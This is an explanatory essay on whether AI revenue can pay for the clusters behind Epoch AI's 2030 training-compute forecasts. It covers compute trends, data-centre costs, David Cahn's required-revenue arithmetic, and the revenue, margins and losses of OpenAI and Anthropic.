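# Will AI revenue justify the spending behind Epoch AI's 2030 scaling forecasts?

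## Epoch AI's 2024 forecast and what it would cost

AI companies have trained their leading models with more and more computing power. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI forecast that this growth could continue until 2030, using clusters of chips costing hundreds of billions of dollars. One objection is that AI will not earn enough to pay for such clusters, so the growth will slow or stop.

A training run is the computation, usually months long, that produces an AI model. Thousands of chips process a huge body of text and other data, gradually adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly 2e25 FLOP, which means a 2 followed by 25 zeros.

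Epoch concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Such a run would use ten thousand times as much compute as GPT-4's. Epoch estimated a similar increase from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text, to GPT-4.

### How Epoch reached 2e29 FLOP

The 2e29 FLOP figure comes from a simple extrapolation. The largest training runs of 2024 used about 5e25 FLOP, and training compute had been growing about fourfold each year. Six more years at that rate would multiply 5e25 by 4^6, or 4,096, giving about 2e29. This is faster than the growth of mobile phone use, which about doubled each year at its peak.

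Most of Epoch's work went into checking whether physical limits would hold back scaling. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. Electric power would allow 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP if a developer spread the run over several sites. Chip manufacturing would allow 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP, and the supply of training data 6e28 to 2e32. Latency, the unavoidable delay when many calculations must be done one after another, would cap runs at 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP. Epoch expected power to limit runs first, followed by chips.

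The low ends of the first three ranges are below 2e29, so a shortage of power, chips or data could keep training below that level even if money were plentiful. Epoch's word "likely" allows for that possibility.

### Training compute in 2026

At fourfold growth a year, training compute would reach 8e26 FLOP in 2026, 16 times its 2024 level. The best public estimates are close to that figure.

In October 2026 the New York Times published figures, drawing on Epoch's estimates, for the number of calculations that went into each generation of OpenAI's models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed the figure for GPT-6 Astra, released that year, as nearly an octillion, or just under 1e27. OpenAI's disclosures about the hardware are consistent with that figure. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called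 it OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. If each chip can do 2.5e15 operations a second and the run kept them 40% busy for 100 days, the total is about 9e26. The 40% and the 100 days are guesses, but reasonable ones, and only quite different values would move the total far from the forecast path.

| Year | Fourfold path (FLOP) | Large runs, as estimated |
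|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5e25 | about 5e25 (starting point) |
| 2025 | 2e26 | Grok 4, about 5e26 |
| 2026 | 8e26 | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 1e27 |
| 2027 | 3.2e27 | |
| 2028 | 1.3e28 | |
| 2029 | 5e28 | |
| 2030 | 2e29 | |

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. If that were really the largest run, training would be only about four months behind the forecast path. By then, Epoch had raised its estimate of growth in training compute since 2020 to roughly fivefold a year, with a range of four to six.

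Growth has also been uneven. Grok 4 was well ahead of the path in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used only twice as much training compute. OpenAI's training compute even fell for a while. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* argues that OpenAI could have used more compute in the later stages of GPT-5's training, but did not want to lose time to competitors. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with OpenAI's next flagship model, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests that it did.

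Training compute would have to grow about 200-fold from GPT-6 Astra to reach 2e29 FLOP. Longer training runs are one of the cheaper ways to increase compute, and Epoch AI found that they had supplied about a third of the growth since 2018. But developers cannot keep lengthening them, because a model that takes more than a year to train risks being out of date when it is finished. Epoch warned that growth might slow after 2027 for this reason, unless developers make up the difference with more chips, which would cost more. PC Gamer reported that OpenAI already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. Four times as many chips as GPT-6 Astra used, of the same kind and running for as long, would do nearly 4e27 FLOP, which is a little above the path for 2027.

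The world's stock of chips is not an obvious obstacle yet. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training runs have grown faster, so the biggest run takes a rising share of the total. But in 2025 Epoch put that share at only about 2.5%, and at these rates it would still be under 10% in 2030.

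### What a cluster costs, and what a model costs

A cluster is the set of chips on which a developer trains a model, along with the data centre that houses them. The cluster cost is its up-front price, which accountants class as capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the cluster for a 2e29 FLOP training run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Its 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimated $200 billion, close to 1% of annual US output.

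A rough estimate based on the cost of an existing data centre gives a similar figure. Epoch's 2024 forecast started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on a cluster of 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts of power. A 2e29 FLOP run would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs would together cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs it for the AI developer Anthropic. It has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. At that price, 6 gigawatts would cost about $190 billion. The price per gigawatt could well change by 2030, because each new generation of chips provides more computing per watt and also costs more per watt.

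The money may also have to be spent before 2030. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If that pace held, a single site would reach 6 gigawatts around the end of 2028.

Few organisations can spend this much. The largest owners of data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. These five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

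Only part of a $200 billion cluster's price belongs to any one model, however, because the cluster can train other models or answer customers' requests for the rest of its life. That part is the model's amortised cost. Suppose the cluster lasts five years and loses $40 billion of its value each year. A model that occupies it for six months then costs $20 billion. Epoch's 2024 forecast allowed for runs of two to nine months, which would cost between about $7 billion and $30 billion on the same assumptions.

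The spending trend in Epoch's 2024 forecast is for training runs, on which spending had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The computing used had been growing faster, at fourfold a year, because each year a dollar bought about 1.6 times as many operations. More recent figures suggest slightly slower growth in cost. Using Epoch's data to July 2026, Poleg found in *The price of the frontier* that the amortised cost of the most expensive run, after inflation, had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would have meant a rise of about twentyfold.

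Hundreds of millions of dollars is far less than developers now spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The cost of a model's final training run excludes the experiments that precede it and the computing that serves customers afterwards. AI revenue has to cover all of these, so the amortised cost of one model badly understates the revenue needed.

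Epoch also put Anthropic's spending at close to $40 billion "on an annualized basis", which is the quarter's figure multiplied by four. Companies often report their sales in a similar way, as run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $1 billion of services last month has a run-rate of $12 billion. It may never book that much in a year, or it may book far more over the next twelve months if it is growing fast.

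### Would anyone pay?

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch estimated what would be technically feasible and left a thorough analysis of investment decisions out of scope. It said only that it was "at least plausible" that companies or governments would fund the scaling. The forecast of feasibility could still be right even if they do not.

The physical limits on scaling also depend partly on money. Epoch's estimates of chip supply assume that manufacturers keep expanding their factories, and Epoch acknowledged that capacity might fall short without much faster capital spending. Manufacturers build when they expect customers, so a loss of confidence among investors would reduce the supply of chips as well as the demand for them.

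The objection applies more strongly to the 2025 follow-up, in which Epoch AI went further and claimed that both investment and computing would likely keep growing exponentially to 2030. Epoch AI itself listed a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

In 2024, Epoch AI gave several reasons to think that investors might fund this scaling. Models had kept improving as they grew, and spending had kept rising with them. The press had reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data centre called Stargate, which might cost $100 billion and open in 2028. Epoch also suggested that a model such as GPT-5 might persuade investors if it earned over $20 billion in its first year. Its most ambitious argument concerned labour, for which employers worldwide pay roughly $60 trillion a year. If AI could effectively substitute for human labour, Epoch argued,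 it would make economic sense to invest trillions of dollars to capture even a fraction of that annual pay.

The arithmetic holds up. If $1 trillion of data centres wear out in five years, their owners must recover $200 billion a year, before paying for electricity, staff or a return to investors. That is a third of 1% of all pay worldwide. Even if the other costs tripled the requirement, it would be 1%. Epoch also left out any extra growth that automation might bring, though it cited standard economic models in which replacing most human labour speeds up economic growth tenfold or more.

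The argument depends on AI being able to do people's jobs, which is a much stronger requirement than helping people do them. An assistant that makes an accountant 10% faster may be well worth buying, but the employer has no reason to pay as much for it as the accountant's salary. Investors would also have to commit much of the money before anyone knew whether the larger models could replace workers, because a developer has to build the cluster to find out. In its 2025 report, Epoch used a weaker condition. It said that AI might justify the investment by automating significant tasks, but that the gains would depend on deploying it cost-effectively.

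Even if AI did replace workers, the owners of the chips would not receive all of those workers' pay. A business will replace a $60,000 employee with an AI service only if the service costs less, and the business keeps the saving. If several developers sell similar services, competition pushes the price down further, towards the cost of running the chips. Some of the benefit then reaches the public as cheaper goods. The $60 trillion is also based on today's wages, and a cheap substitute for labour would tend to lower the pay of the people it competes with. AI could therefore create enormous value while the companies that paid for it earned far less than that in revenue.

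Timing adds to the problem, because chips lose their value within a few years. Epoch's labour argument doesn't depend on a date, since $60 trillion a year will be as attractive in 2040 as in 2030. But a company that fills a data centre in 2027 with chips it expects to last five years has to recover their cost from customers by about 2032, whatever AI does to the labour market after that.

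## David Cahn's calculation of the revenue AI must earn

In 2023, David Cahn, an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, estimated that AI products would have to earn $200 billion to justify the data centres behind them. By July 2026, his estimate had risen to $1.5 trillion. Cahn was writing about returns on investment and not replying to Epoch, but his arithmetic can be used to quantify the objection that AI won't earn enough to pay for the spending behind Epoch's forecast.

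### The formula

In *AI's $200B Question* (2023), Cahn assumed that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, would be selling GPUs at a rate of $50 billion a year by the end of 2023. He doubled this to $100 billion to cover whole data centres, because chips are about half their cost.

Cahn then doubled the data-centre cost again, because the businesses that use the chips need to make money too. He assumed they have a gross margin of 50%, meaning that half of their revenue is left after the direct cost of providing their services. Such a business has to sell $2 of services for every $1 it spends on computing, so $100 billion of data centres requires $200 billion of sales. This $200 billion is the required revenue, the lifetime sales to end customers needed to pay back one year of data-centre capex.

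Cahn compared the $200 billion with a deliberately generous guess at AI revenue. He counted the $1 billion a year that OpenAI was reportedly earning, then assumed $10 billion each for Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple, and $5 billion each for Oracle, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, X and Tesla. The total was $71 billion, which left a shortfall that Cahn put at more than $125 billion.

By June 2024, Nvidia's annualised sales had roughly tripled to $150 billion, so the same two doublings gave required AI revenue of $600 billion. In Sequoia Capital's *AI’s $600B Question*, Cahn kept his generous guesses of companies' AI revenue, added a few more companies and still found a $500 billion shortfall. That implies about $100 billion of AI revenue, although OpenAI, by far the biggest seller, was reportedly earning $3.4 billion at the time. A year later, he wrote in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are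 Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* that his figures for the big technology companies had probably been too high.

That 2025 essay also raised the required revenue to $840 billion. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, brought it up to $1.5 trillion.

| Date of estimate | Nvidia's data-centre sales, annualised | Data-centre spending | Required revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $50 billion | $100 billion | $200 billion |
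| June 2024 | about $150 billion | $300 billion | $600 billion |
| June 2025 | $210 billion | $420 billion | $840 billion |
| July 2026 | about $375 billion | $750 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The sales figures are partly forecasts because Cahn uses the annual rate he expects Nvidia to reach by the end of the year. Nvidia sold $51.2 billion to data centres in the quarter to October 2025, or about $205 billion a year, close to the $210 billion he assumed. His 2026 figure already looks low, because Nvidia reported $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. His formula converts that to $1.7 trillion in required AI revenue.

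Nvidia's next quarter should raise the required revenue again. The company forecast total sales of about $130 billion, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia Forecasts $130 Billion in Fourth-Quarter Revenue, Plus or Minus 3%* (2026) notes that the quarter includes an extra week. If data centres keep their 93% share of sales, the required revenue would be about $1.8 trillion after adjusting for that week.

### What the $1.5 trillion measures

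The $1.5 trillion is the revenue AI must earn, which is about twice what companies are spending. Cahn also reaches this figure by taking the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected the hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 and doubling it for the margin.

The $1.5 trillion is also a lifetime total, which data centres built in 2026 have to bring in before they wear out, not in 2026 alone. Data centres built in earlier years have their own requirements. Cahn puts the total since the launch of ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion, about the sum of the four figures in the table.

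This makes the "hole" hard to interpret, because Cahn compared one year of AI revenue with revenue that the chips have several years to earn. If each year's data centres earned their required revenue evenly over five years, the industry would need about $630 billion a year once everything bought from 2023 to 2026 was running, well under half of the headline figure. But if companies kept spending $750 billion a year, that requirement would rise as more data centres opened, reaching roughly $1.5 trillion a year around 2030, when five years' worth would be running. If annual spending kept growing, AI would have to earn more than that.

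### Why Cahn rejects the comparison with railways

Some critics of the 2023 post compared GPUs to railways, where the track comes first and the trains and towns come later. Cahn agreed that the uses would come, but he doubted that the people paying for the chips would be the ones to profit.

One reason is pricing power. There is only room for so many railway lines between San Francisco and Los Angeles, so whoever owns one can charge well above the cost of running trains. An hour on a GPU is much the same whoever sells it, and new companies kept entering the GPU rental business. Cahn compared this to airlines, which have high fixed costs but can carry one more passenger for very little. Competition in such industries tends to push prices down towards the cost of serving one more customer, which is too low to cover the fixed costs.

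The other big difference is depreciation. Chips keep improving, so they become obsolete sooner than railroad track does. Cahn's example was Nvidia's B100, which he expected to perform 2.5 times as well as the H100 for 25% more money. That is twice the performance per dollar, so a company that had just bought H100s would soon face competitors paying half as much for the same computing power.

Cahn added that even the railways ruined many of their investors. He expected the same of AI, with the harm falling mainly on investors while start-ups benefited from cheap computing. But he wrote in the same essay that AI will create "a huge amount of economic value".

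Prices have not yet fallen as this argument would suggest. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that an AI data centre would pay for itself in about a year at on-demand rental prices, which a business without pricing power would be unlikely to achieve. However, the estimate in effect assumes that customers rent the chips all year at the full hourly price, and large customers usually negotiate discounts. Rent also differs from the revenue Cahn is asking about, because a start-up can pay its rent with investors' money for years without finding enough customers of its own.

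Cahn wrote in 2023 that companies were already overbuilding GPU capacity, but buyers were still short of it in 2026. Partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that GPU prices had recovered after falling and that nearly every chip was sold before it was made, according to 董静's *顶尖风投a16z*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The partners had an interest in saying this because they were launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure. A shortage in 2026 also doesn't show what a 2026 chip will earn in 2030, when it will compete with several newer generations.

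The yearly cost of a data centre depends heavily on how long its chips stay useful. Epoch AI estimated that cost, including the cost of capital, at about $8.5 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. It would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if the equipment lasted seven.

Cahn has become more positive about AI revenue. At the end of 2025, *AI in 2026* (Cahn, 2025) still described this revenue as limited, at tens of billions of dollars a year against trillions of planned investment over five years. Cahn predicted a year of delays in building data centres, but expected people to keep adopting AI quickly. In the July 2026 update, he wrote that AI coding had opened a clearer path to earning back the capex and that "we should all stand in awe" of growth like Anthropic's. He nevertheless raised the required revenue because spending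 had also accelerated.

### How well the formula holds up

Epoch's cost estimates offer a check on the first doubling. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a May 2026 breakdown for a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre, which costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, which is the up-front and running costs spread over the data centre's life, so the total is about 1.7 times the cost of the servers. Epoch's figures imply that servers make up about $21 billion of the up-front cost, which gives a multiplier of 1.8 when running costs are excluded.

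Epoch AI's earlier *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* implies a lower multiplier of about 1.5. It put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Applying that multiplier to Nvidia's sales would cut the July 2026 requirement from $1.5 trillion to about $1.1 trillion. But Nvidia doesn't receive all the money spent on servers and other hardware, because other companies supply some of the parts and assemble the machines. The right multiplier for Nvidia's sales is therefore higher than these estimates, and two is a reasonable round number.

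Cahn's original explanation for it was wrong, though. In 2023 he wrote that each dollar of GPUs needed about a dollar of energy. On Epoch's assumptions about electricity prices and use, a one-gigawatt data centre uses about $0.6 billion of electricity a year, or $3 billion over five years, which is about 14 cents for each dollar of servers. Cahn corrected the explanation in 2024, saying that the other half also covered buildings, backup generators and other equipment.

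Cahn now expects the formula to underestimate the requirement. It misses data centres that use other companies' chips, such as Google's TPUs, and rising memory prices have made the rest of a data centre more expensive relative to its GPUs. Starting from hyperscaler capex avoids both problems, but some of that capex isn't for AI. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that about 75% of it is. Doubling 75% of $750 billion gives about $1.1 trillion. This method also leaves out AI chip buyers that aren't hyperscalers, so the close match between Cahn's two methods is partly luck.

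The 50% margin is the weakest part of the formula because it is an assumption. With $750 billion of capex, a 30% margin would require about $1.1 trillion of revenue and a 70% margin $2.5 trillion. In 2023 Cahn applied the margin only to the business using the chips, and noted that the cloud company renting them out would need a profit on top. In 2026 he uses a single 50% margin to cover both. If each company needed its own 50% margin, the revenue required for 2026 alone would double to $3 trillion.

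Cahn's formula counts a dollar of revenue earned in five years the same as one earned tomorrow, although companies have to pay for the chips at the start. He says an AI data centre takes about two years to build. At 10% interest, a company that borrows $100 two years before its first sale owes $121 by the time customers start paying.

It is also hard to say what counts as AI revenue. When Meta uses AI to choose which advertisements to show, it reports the extra money as advertising revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of that revenue came from AI. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* estimated that companies might earn roughly $400 billion from better-targeted advertising, compared with a little over $200 billion from AI subscriptions.

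Some of the benefit may never appear as extra revenue. If Google spends heavily on AI to stop people leaving its search engine, success means its search revenue stays the same. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) calls this kind of spending defensive, and warns that it can still destroy value if the new data centres earn too little. The spending may be worth it to Google, but it doesn't help fill Cahn's hole because it brings in no new revenue.

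Guido Appenzeller, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, took this further in a reply to Cahn's first post. Ben's Bites' *a16z investor* summarises his argument that AI will become part of all software, so the world can spread the cost of GPUs over the $5 trillion it spends on information technology each year. That was a strong reply in 2023, when $50 billion of GPUs was only 1% of the total. At Nvidia's current rate of $430 billion a year, chips alone would be nearly 9% of that $5 trillion, and the required revenue would be about a third of it. To earn that much, AI would have to replace a good deal of existing spending or attract a lot of new money.

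### Paying for one cluster and paying for the industry

Epoch's $200 billion estimate for a 2e29 FLOP cluster already covers the data centre as well as the chips, so only the doubling for the margin applies. The cluster would need to bring in about $400 billion over its life, or $80 billion a year for five years.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* has a payback condition that shows where the $80 billion would go. Each year, AI revenue must be at least

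capex ÷ L + running costs + r × K

where L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital still invested in it and r is the yearly return that investors require. For this cluster, capex ÷ L is $40 billion. Running costs would be about $5 billion, assuming 6 gigawatts at Epoch's $0.9 billion each. If investors want 10%, their return is $20 billion in the first year, when the full $200 billion is still tied up, and $4 billion in the fifth. The total falls from $65 billion to $49 billion. Sales of $80 billion a year would therefore cover the cluster and leave $15 billion to $31 billion a year for researchers, other staff and profit. A margin of 50% sounds lavish, but much of it goes on interest and electricity.

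Unlike the $400 billion, the $1.5 trillion covers a whole year of data-centre building by many companies, and most of those data centres will never take part in a record training run. In 2026 the hyperscalers were already spending enough each year to pay for more than three $200 billion clusters. One rich company could still build the cluster that Epoch described even if AI revenue fell well short of $1.5 trillion and many investors lost money.

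But justifying the forecast as a whole would take more than $80 billion a year in revenue. A cluster earns nothing from customers while it is training a model, so the developer also has to pay for other chips to serve them. Its competitors would probably want clusters of a similar size, too.

By 2030, the two tests could require very different amounts of revenue. If the $200 billion cluster made up a tenth of the world's AI computing, all that computing would cost about $2 trillion at the same price. Doubling that for the margin and spreading it over five years gives roughly $800 billion in revenue a year, ten times what the cluster alone would need. If the cluster's share were smaller, the industry would need more.

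## Epoch's 2025 reply from revenue growth, and how revenue has grown since

In September 2025, Epoch AI replied to the objection about money by pointing to how fast AI revenue was growing. If revenue kept tripling each year, the leading developers would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, which is comparable to the cost of a $200 billion cluster. Revenue has grown faster than that since, although growth slowed in the autumn of 2026.

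### The argument

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a summary of the longer *AI in 2030*, discusses six reasons scaling might slow down. One is that scaling becomes too expensive and developers stop investing. Epoch accepted that this could happen but saw little sign of it.

The longer report puts the leading developers' revenue growth at about threefold a year, though the caption to its revenue chart gives a range of two- to threefold. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run-rate of about $6.5 billion at the start of 2025. That would pass $200 billion early in 2028 if it tripled every year, but not until the end of 2029 if it doubled.

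On this view, developers spend some money, see whether sales rise, and then spend more, so nobody has to bet $200 billion in 2025 on a product for 2030. Epoch AI wrote that developers would have "clear evidence for their value at each stage".

Epoch also inferred investors' expectations from Nvidia's share price. Nvidia's revenue would have to grow to about $200 billion a year to justify that price at the profit margins of the time, which suggested that customers would spend even more on AI services. Nvidia's data-centre sales alone reached that rate in the quarter to October 2025. But these sales are the spending that AI revenue has to justify, so they aren't evidence that the chips are paying for themselves.

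Spending plans pointed the same way. Developers and chipmakers were already planning clusters big enough to keep scaling on trend until at least 2028.

Epoch also cited GATE, a 2025 economic model by Erdil and colleagues in which a large enough training run can automate every work task. In the model, the optimal level of AI investment soon exceeds a tenth of world output. That result depends on full automation being possible, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that.

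### How revenue has grown since

OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, and Anthropic with $9 billion. If their combined $29 billion tripled in 2026, it would reach $87 billion by the end of the year.

They passed that months early. You and Bye (2026) put the combined run-rate at $105 billion in August in an Epoch newsletter, *An update on AI’s most important number*. Anthropic then reported a run-rate of $81 billion as of October 31 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, ahead of its first sale of shares to the public, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

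| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Threefold path from end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | $29 billion |
| Start of August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | $55 billion |
| End of October 2026 | about $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | $72 billion |
| End of December 2026 | | | | $87 billion |

Revenue is ahead of Epoch's trend because of Anthropic, whose run-rate grew ninefold in ten months, while OpenAI's grew about 2.5-fold in eleven. Both companies grew faster than they had planned. When Epoch AI compared their revenue, it cited reports that OpenAI was budgeting for 2.2-fold growth in 2026 and that Anthropic expected fourfold at most.

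However, growth has slowed since the summer. OpenAI's run-rate didn't change between September and November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that attributes this to the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model, and to customers not increasing their spending. Anthropic grew by about 25% between the end of July and the end of October, equivalent to 2.4-fold a year. Revenue is far above Epoch's trend but is now growing more slowly than the trend, and a few months are too short to show whether that will last.

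### Run-rates and booked revenue

Run-rate figures can be misleading, especially when they are reported second-hand. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI later told investors that its annualised revenue had been about $50 billion at that time.

The two companies also calculate run-rates differently. Anthropic scales up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges to a full year. It warns that outsiders have not verified the data and that the result is not a forecast. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage.

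Booked revenue for the year is lower than the year-end run-rate because it includes the earlier months, when sales were smaller. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's booked revenue for 2025 at $4.6 billion, about half its run-rate at the end of that year. OpenAI booked about $13 billion in 2025.

But booked revenue has also grown much faster than threefold. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter to $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Those figures imply about $22 billion for its first nine months. If both companies' fourth-quarter revenue only matched their third, they would book about $83 billion in 2026, nearly five times their 2025 total.

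When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only the share it receives. This makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI, and it inflates the growth of their combined revenue as Anthropic becomes a bigger part of the total. But the effect is too small to change the result. Even if half of Anthropic's run-rate were excluded, the two companies would have about $90 billion between them, still above Epoch's path for the end of the year. Cahn's required revenue also measures what end customers pay, so Anthropic's method suits his question better than OpenAI's.

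### Did GPT-5 earn $20 billion?

Taken literally, GPT-5 fell far short of the $20 billion in first-year revenue that Epoch set as a test in 2024. OpenAI released the model in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.2 four months later. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimated that OpenAI earned about $6 billion from all its products in those four months.

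But OpenAI's customers moved to newer models and kept paying. OpenAI's total revenue over the twelve months after GPT-5's release was about $23 billion, judging by the quarterly figures. So the company as a whole passed the test, which is probably what investors care about.

But this revenue growth is weak evidence that larger training runs pay off. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so OpenAI reached $20 billion in revenue without the increase in scale that Epoch had expected investors to judge.

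### How long can revenue keep growing this fast?

Companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger. You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year. They also calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling, it would match today's world economy in about six years. Growth therefore has to slow within that time unless AI transforms the economy.

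Epoch's forecast can survive a considerable slowdown. The table projects the combined run-rate of $131 billion forward by four years.

| Growth each year | Combined run-rate in late 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.5-fold | $660 billion |
| 1.25-fold, typical of mature technology giants | $320 billion |

All three figures far exceed the $80 billion a year that one $200 billion cluster would need. The whole industry might need roughly $800 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic would earn at 1.5-fold growth. But other companies sell AI too. You and Bye cite an estimate from the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August, nearly twice what the two companies were earning. If the rest of the market grew as fast as these two companies, 1.5-fold growth would be enough.

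Whether growth falls further than that depends partly on what caused the jump in 2026. You and Bye suggest that AI coding agents became good enough for many more customers around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. ChatGPT had a similar effect earlier, when OpenAI's revenue went from $28 million in 2022 to a run-rate of $1 billion in 2023. It then grew more slowly, tripling in 2024. Growth from coding may now slow in the same way. Another jump would require AI to become good enough at something else, such as running large projects or doing office work outside programming.

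Some evidence suggests that demand is broad. Anthropic had 950 business customers paying over $100,000 a year in September 2025 and 11,900 a year later, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). According to You and Bye, this kind of spread could increase revenue greatly even without better models. They would still expect a trillion-dollar industry eventually if the two companies passed $300 billion a year in revenue by August 2027 and AI then stopped improving. But a new flagship model did not lead OpenAI's customers to spend more in the autumn, which is a reason for caution.

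The value of the work also limits what customers will pay. Epoch predicted in 2025 that AI assistants would eventually raise productivity by 10% to 20% on tasks in many scientific fields, based on the experience of software engineers. If AI did the same in jobs that account for a third of the world's $60 trillion in annual pay, the gain would be worth $2 trillion to $4 trillion a year. Revenue of $660 billion would be between a sixth and a third of that, which customers might well accept. Revenue of $2.1 trillion would be at least half of the gain, and possibly all of it, leaving customers little reason to buy. For revenue to double every year until 2030, AI would therefore probably have to replace workers or raise productivity much more than Epoch predicted for assistants.

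Investors appear to expect something between the two. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030, at gross margins of 40% to 50%. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. If the required revenue rises in proportion, investors expect roughly $540 billion to $700 billion from Anthropic alone in 2030, or growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Like Nvidia's share price in 2025, the valuation is evidence of what investors believe, and they could be wrong.

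### Revenue and profit

A developer with $200 billion of annual revenue could not spend all of it on a cluster, because much of it goes on serving customers. Sevilla and colleagues calculated that OpenAI earned $6 billion while GPT-5 was its flagship model and spent about $4 billion of it on the computing needed to answer users. That left a gross margin of about 30%, compared with 60% to 80% for a typical software company. OpenAI spent almost all of the rest on staff, marketing and administration.

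Nearly half of the computing cost came from people who use ChatGPT for free. Without them, the gross margin would have been about 60%, so OpenAI was making good money on its paying customers. It has begun showing advertisements to free users, which could offset some of their cost.

The larger problem was the cost of research and development. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in the four months before GPT-5's release and made a gross profit of about $2 billion in the four months after. GPT-5 could have earned back more if it had lasted longer, but competitors were catching up. Sevilla and colleagues compare AI models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly.

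They don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment. Some of the research will help with later models, and investors often tolerate losses while a company is growing. Uber, for example, built up a $32.5 billion deficit over 14 years before its first profitable year. But this defence works only if revenue eventually outgrows the cost of research. Epoch expects training costs to keep growing two- to threefold a year. If research spending grew 2.5-fold a year and revenue only 1.5-fold, research spending as a share of revenue would grow nearly eightfold in four years. Developers would have to slow their spending long before then, even if revenue were still rising.

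Anthropic's accounts show that a leading developer can come close to covering its costs while growing. For each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, it earned less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. In the first half of 2026, its operating cash flow exceeded its capital expenditure by $3.45 billion.

In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. It would still have made a profit without $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and the shares it gives to staff, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19%.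 The 15% overstates Anthropic's profitability, because shares given to staff are a cost to the company's other owners.

OpenAI is much further from making a profit. By its own adjusted measure, it lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter on $10 billion of revenue. Its margin improved from -150% to -109%, but its loss grew by $800 million. Together, the two companies had an adjusted loss of more than $8 billion in three months.

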